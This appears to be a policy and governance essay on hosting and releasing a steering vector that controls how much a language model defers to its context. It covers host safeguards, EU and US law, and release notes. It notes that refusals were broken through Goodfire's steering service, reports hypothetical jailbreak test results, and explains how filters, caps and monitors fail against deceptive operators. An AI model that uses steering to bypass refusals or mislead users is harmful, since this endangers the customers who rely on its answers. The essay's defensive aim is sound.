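Goodfire launched its first public steering tool in September 2024. According to *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the company removed many harmful features from the tool and filtered users' messages and the model's replies. Safety researchers could ask for access to the removed features. The tool also limited each feature's strength, in either direction, to the highest value the company had seen that feature reach in a set of sample texts.

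Filtering out features with harmful descriptions would not have caught the "brand identity" feature that Korznikov and colleagues later used to break refusals through Goodfire's service. The filters also applied only inside the service. Goodfire released autoencoders that powered the service (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*), and anyone who downloaded them could steer on their own computer. Goodfire has since retired its demonstration and interface, according to a notice from February 2026, so work that depended on them has to move elsewhere.

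Neuronpedia, which is still running, allows much more. Neuronpedia's *Steering* explains how users can choose any listed feature on a supported model, or upload their own vector, and set its strength. Someone could therefore upload a deference vector even if the site's staff had not chosen to offer one. The site returns the steered reply next to the normal one. It allows 240 steering requests an hour, or 5,760 a day, which is enough to run a small shop's chatbot.

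The guide mentions no filter on harmful replies. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) forbids illegal use, but adds, "We're not sure how you could use Neuronpedia to do anything illegal". The site saves steering results, but other users can't browse them unless their creator shares a link. These terms suit a research tool, but a company that sold steering to businesses would need stricter ones.

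### Limits a host can set, and how they fail

Hosts can borrow some methods from work on more serious misuse. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, groups current safeguards into five practices: filtering training data, training models to behave safely, monitoring use, controlling access and testing models before deployment. Monitoring and access control work only while the developer or host runs the model, so neither protects a downloaded file.

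The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists identity checks, tiered access and gradual release among the ways developers control access. The GovAI review concerns weapons and cyberattacks, where dangerous requests are often easy to recognize. But a retailer's chatbot that calls a recalled heater safe produces an ordinary-looking sentence, so a monitor that works well against weapons requests could miss it.

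**A capped strength.** A host can limit how strongly customers apply the control. A single limit won't suit every vector, because the same strength can have very different effects with different vectors. When Ramp Labs steered a Qwen model, it found that a strength that gently moved the model towards "expense management" might ruin its output for "17th-century Dutch painting". A host that lets customers combine vectors also has to limit their combined strength, since several weak effects can add up to a strong one.

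A host can instead limit where the activations end up. Neuronpedia offers this method, which it calls a projection cap. If u is the direction, scaled to length one, and c is the highest position allowed along it, the change is

h′ = h − max(0, u·h − c)u

If two prompts start at positions 2 and 7 and the cap is 3, the first stays at 2 and the second moves down to 3. An additive control with a push of 2 would move them to 4 and 9, so limiting the push does not limit the final position. A control that can raise or lower the position needs a minimum as well as a cap.

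Neither kind of cap limits how far the model defers to its context. A customer who has reached the cap can still add more text supporting a false claim, and adding such text moved Llama further than steering did.

A host could let customers move the control in **only one direction**, either raising deference or lowering it. If customers can only raise it, they can't use the control to make a chatbot ignore a recall notice, but honest customers also can't use it to resist planted pages. The host should base the choice on measurements from its own model, because the stronger direction differs between models. This limit works only in a hosted service, because anyone who has the vector can reverse its effect by changing the sign.

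**Operator-only access.** The host can let the company that runs a chatbot (the operator) change the setting, but not the chatbot's users. Users then can't weaken the operator's rules by turning deference down. But the operator is also the party with the most to gain from deceiving users, so this restriction helps only if the host also checks who its operators are and what they do.

**Filters on steered replies.** A filter can block recognisably harmful text, such as instructions for fraud. But even a good filter raises many false alarms when harmful replies are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies are harmful, and the filter flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It will flag 95 harmful replies and 999 harmless ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged replies is harmful.

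False claims are harder to filter because they may contain no suspicious words. The host could also generate each answer with the control off and compare the two. In the heater example, the normal reply would probably mention the recall and the steered reply would not. But honest uses also produce differences, such as when a shop's new price list contradicts the prices the model learned in training. The host would therefore have to review a sample of the differing replies by subject, starting with health and product safety. Generating two replies would also roughly double its computing costs.

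**Logs.** The host can record the account and the control's version and strength for each reply. This record could expose an operator who turns the control on only when customers ask about one product. But it helps only if someone reviews it, which usually happens after users have seen the false answers. Storing conversations also creates a privacy risk, and a law firm may refuse to let a host keep its contracts. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* reviews monitoring and related methods and concludes that none is wholly reliable.

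**Disclosure to end users.** An operator could tell users that its chatbot gives priority to the shop's own documents. Only honest operators will do this unless the host makes it a condition of access and checks that they comply. The host could also publish a list of chatbots that use the control, which an operator couldn't take down as it could a notice on its own website. Few customers would look at the list, but journalists and auditors might.

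These limits work better together. Logs give the host grounds to ban an operator, and identity checks keep that operator from returning under another name. None of these limits would affect an operator that runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

### What the law covers

The main AI laws regulate models, their developers and systems in use, but barely address a separate file of a few thousand numbers. The table shows the legal position in December 2026.

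| Law | Is a separate control file covered? | Its author | The model's developer | The deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | No express rule | No duties for an ordinary vector | Documentation, copyright and training-data duties, with more for models posing systemic risk | No duties under these rules |
| EU rules for high-risk systems, mostly from December 2027 | Yes, as a component | Written agreement with the system's provider, unless the file is free and open source | The same kind of agreement when it supplies the model | Duties on use, or a provider's duties after a substantial modification |
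| EU bans and transparency rules | No express rule | No separate duty | Duties when it also provides the chatbot | A ban on some harmful deception, and some disclosure duties |
| California's SB 53 | No express rule | None, unless it is also a frontier developer | Safety frameworks, public reports and incident reports | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No separate duty reported | None reported | Safety frameworks and incident reports | None reported |
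| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | No separate duty reported | None reported | Duties similar to California's, plus audits from 2028 | None reported |
| Pending federal bills | No separate duty reported | None reported | Evaluations, and in one draft liability for some harm | None reported |

### The EU's compute test

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Amendments in July 2026 delayed other parts of the Act but, according to the National Law Review, not these duties. The Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, such as Llama-3.1-8B.

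By the Commission's rule of thumb, a language model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

The model therefore qualifies, and Meta is its provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone else who modifies the model becomes a provider only in exceptional circumstances, namely when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, that threshold is 2.4 × 10²³ operations.

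A steering vector comes nowhere near that. If the lab needs 17,000 runs averaging 250 tokens, and running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, the total is

2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 17,000 × 250 = 6.8 × 10¹⁶

The threshold is about 3.5 million times as high. Even if the lab crossed it, the Commission would limit the lab's duties to documenting the change and any new training data.

The answer remains uncertain despite these numbers. The FAQ discusses modifying and fine-tuning a model but does not mention steering, which leaves the weights unchanged. The Commission's guidance is also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that compute is an indicative criterion and that others could count. It adds that the guidelines do not specify what happens when several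 smaller modifications together reach the one-third threshold.

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an outside study for the Commission, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) considered measuring how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. A deference control can change many answers with almost no computing, so it could count as a large change by that measure but a negligible one by compute. The study does not represent the Commission's position, but labs should watch for any move towards such a test.

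### Open-source exemptions and high-risk systems

The EU AI Act has two open-source exemptions that are easy to confuse. One lets providers of general-purpose models skip some documentation if they publish the weights and other technical information under a free and open-source licence. Providers based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. They all still need a copyright policy and a summary of the content used for training. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations.

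The exemption relevant to a separate control file concerns components of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 25* requires a company that supplies a component to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical help the provider needs. This requirement does not apply to tools and components, other than general-purpose models, offered publicly under a free and open-source licence. The European Commission's *Recital 89* still encourages their developers to publish documentation.

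A lab could lose the exemption by charging for a control or for support. The European Commission's *Recital 103* excludes from the exemption any component that someone sells or otherwise makes money from, including through technical support. Posting a file on an open repository does not count as making money. So a lab that gives away its vector but sells help with installing it should check whether it has taken on duties to customers with high-risk systems.

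Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company takes on the duties of a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes an ordinary system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The article does not mention steering, so a company that adds a deference control to its applicant-screening software should assess whether the change is substantial, since the control may affect how the software weighs a CV. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for this category of high-risk system now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026.

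The Act can apply to research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) examines the Act's exceptions for scientific research and argues that the Act often does not account for how AI researchers work. The Act exempts models and systems made solely for scientific research, but a vector that the lab also promotes for commercial document tools may not qualify.

### Deceptive chatbots in the EU

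The Act covers some of the misuse that a deference control makes possible. Article 5 bans AI systems that use purposefully deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A shop that steers its chatbot to recommend a herb in place of blood-pressure tablets could break that rule, whether it uses the control or a hidden prompt, because the ban does not depend on the method. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* shows that the ban also applies to systems released as open source.

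The obvious target of such a case would be the operator rather than the author of a general-purpose vector, though regulators would still have to prove what the operator did. Less serious deception may fall outside the ban, but ordinary consumer law still applies to it.

Article 50 requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, explains that the recent delay for labelling AI-generated content does not apply to this duty. The article does not require operators to disclose steering, so a host that wants users to know about it has to require disclosure by contract.

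A developer that hosts steering for its own closed model is already that model's provider. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also assess risks from its use, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents. The Commission's FAQ does not mention steering, but customers will use the model with the control on, so the provider should test it that way. When the same company makes the model and the system built on it, the EU's AI Office alone oversees that system, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

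### State laws and federal bills in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training Llama-3.1-8B took about 1/140 of that. The total includes fine-tuning and other material modifications a developer makes to an earlier model, but making a vector would add almost nothing. A lab that publishes only a vector for this model therefore has no duties under SB 53.

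SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law does not specify whether a hosted steering control makes a model "substantially modified". Its larger safety duties concern catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars of damage. One shop's false claims about a heater would be far below that level, but a control that made a frontier model help with weapons could matter under the developer's safety framework.

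New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes duties for large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2027, they must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law will also require annual independent audits from 2028. Neither account describes a duty for someone who publishes a control for another company's model.

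No federal law fills this gap. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The article mentions no provision on separate control files. If the SAFE AI Act became law, courts might have to decide whether an action counts as the model's own when another company's vector helped cause it.

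In the United States, deceiving customers can be illegal even without a special AI law, because the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The ban still applies if a shop uses a steering vector to make its chatbot mislead buyers. As in Europe, the main legal risk falls on the deceptive operator, and the main difficulty is finding out what it did.

### A decision for the open-weight model

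The law leaves the lab with the 8-billion-parameter Llama mostly free to choose how to release its vector. The lab should publish everything, along with test results, starting with the findings, the test questions and the code that runs the tests. It should release the vector only after it has completed the tests for sycophancy, planted instructions and refusals.

Suppose the lab sends the model 400 harmful requests disguised with published jailbreaks. The model answers 40 of them with the control off, 46 at the recommended strength and 92 at twice that strength. When the lab instead adds random vectors of the same length as the control at the recommended strength, the model answers between 41 and 49, so the lab has no evidence that the deference direction itself is harmful at that strength. With random vectors twice as long, the model answers at most 60, which shows that the control at twice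 the recommended strength weakens refusals more than a random vector of the same length does.

Given those results, and no clear rise in obedience to planted instructions, the lab can release the vector, recommend the lower setting, and report the higher one's effect. Users can still exceed the recommended strength, but people who want a model that answers harmful requests can already download one. An honest operator who knows about the 92 answers can avoid causing them by accident.

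Because the method and similar code are public, developers of document tools can already make their own vector. Releasing the lab's vector gives them one with known side effects, which is better than an untested one they make in a hurry. Users can also compare altered copies with the lab's signed original.

The decision should change if the vector causes serious harm even at the lowest useful strength. If it makes the model obey many more planted instructions, for example, the lab should try to repair it and test it again. If the repair fails, the lab should publish the findings and the failed tests but not the vector, so that developers who build their own version know which failures to look for.

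The lab should use a standard open licence and put its warnings in the release note. A dishonest operator would probably ignore a licence that forbids deception, and restrictions on use might mean that the licence no longer counts as free and open source under the EU AI Act.

### A decision for a closed model

If the lab also runs a much larger closed model, which customers can reach only by sending text, and finds a similar control in it, the lab should publish its findings without the vector and give vetted researchers remote access. Customers can't steer this model in any other way, so a hosted control could add more misuse than the Llama vector does.

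Outside researchers are especially useful because published measurements on large models are scarce. They should be able to raise and lower the model's deference across a wide range of strengths, including ones the lab would never offer to customers, or they won't find out where the control becomes dangerous. The lab can allow this because it can log every request, forbid use in products and withdraw access. It should publish its selection rules so that the programme doesn't favour well-known institutions, and it should let researchers publish unfavourable results without its approval.

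Before offering the control to customers, the lab should compare it with a written instruction such as "answer only from these documents". If the instruction works nearly as well, the control adds risk for little benefit. If the control works much better, the lab could offer two or three tested settings to operators whose identity it has checked. It shouldn't let them upload vectors or set the strength freely, since it can't test every combination.

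A low-deference setting needs the most caution. The lab could first offer it only for text from outside sources, if it can apply the control to only part of the context. Russinovich's defence shows that this separation is possible for tool results. Until the lab has shown that the separation also works for deference, it should keep the low setting within the research programme.

### What a release note should report

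The note should let an operator reproduce the lab's tests and decide whether the control suits a particular use. It should report:

- The exact model version, the layer and position where the control acts, whether it adds to the activations or replaces a value, and what the model does at positive and negative settings.

- The source of the example texts, the method that produced the vector, and a signature covering the texts, vector and settings.

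- The control's effect in each direction, at every recommended strength and on each test set, alongside random vectors and a plain written instruction, with separate figures for unclear and nonsense replies.

- Accuracy when the context and stored knowledge agree, when a passage is irrelevant, and when no passage is present.

- Changes in agreement with users, in obedience to operators and planted instructions, in answers to harmful requests with and without jailbreaks, and in refusals of harmless ones.

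- Recommended and unsuitable uses, including the kinds of document collection that suit each setting.

- What the lab has not tested, such as other versions of the model, combinations with other vectors, agents and languages other than English.

- The licence, any paid support, and the date and countries of the lab's legal review.

- A contact for reporting problems, a record of changes, and a way for operators to hear about a fault.

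For the closed model, the note would leave out the vector and example texts that might reveal private data. It should also cover who can get access, what limits apply, how long the lab keeps logs and who can read them. In the note, the lab should promise notice before it changes the control or closes the service, except in an emergency, so that operators can test a replacement.
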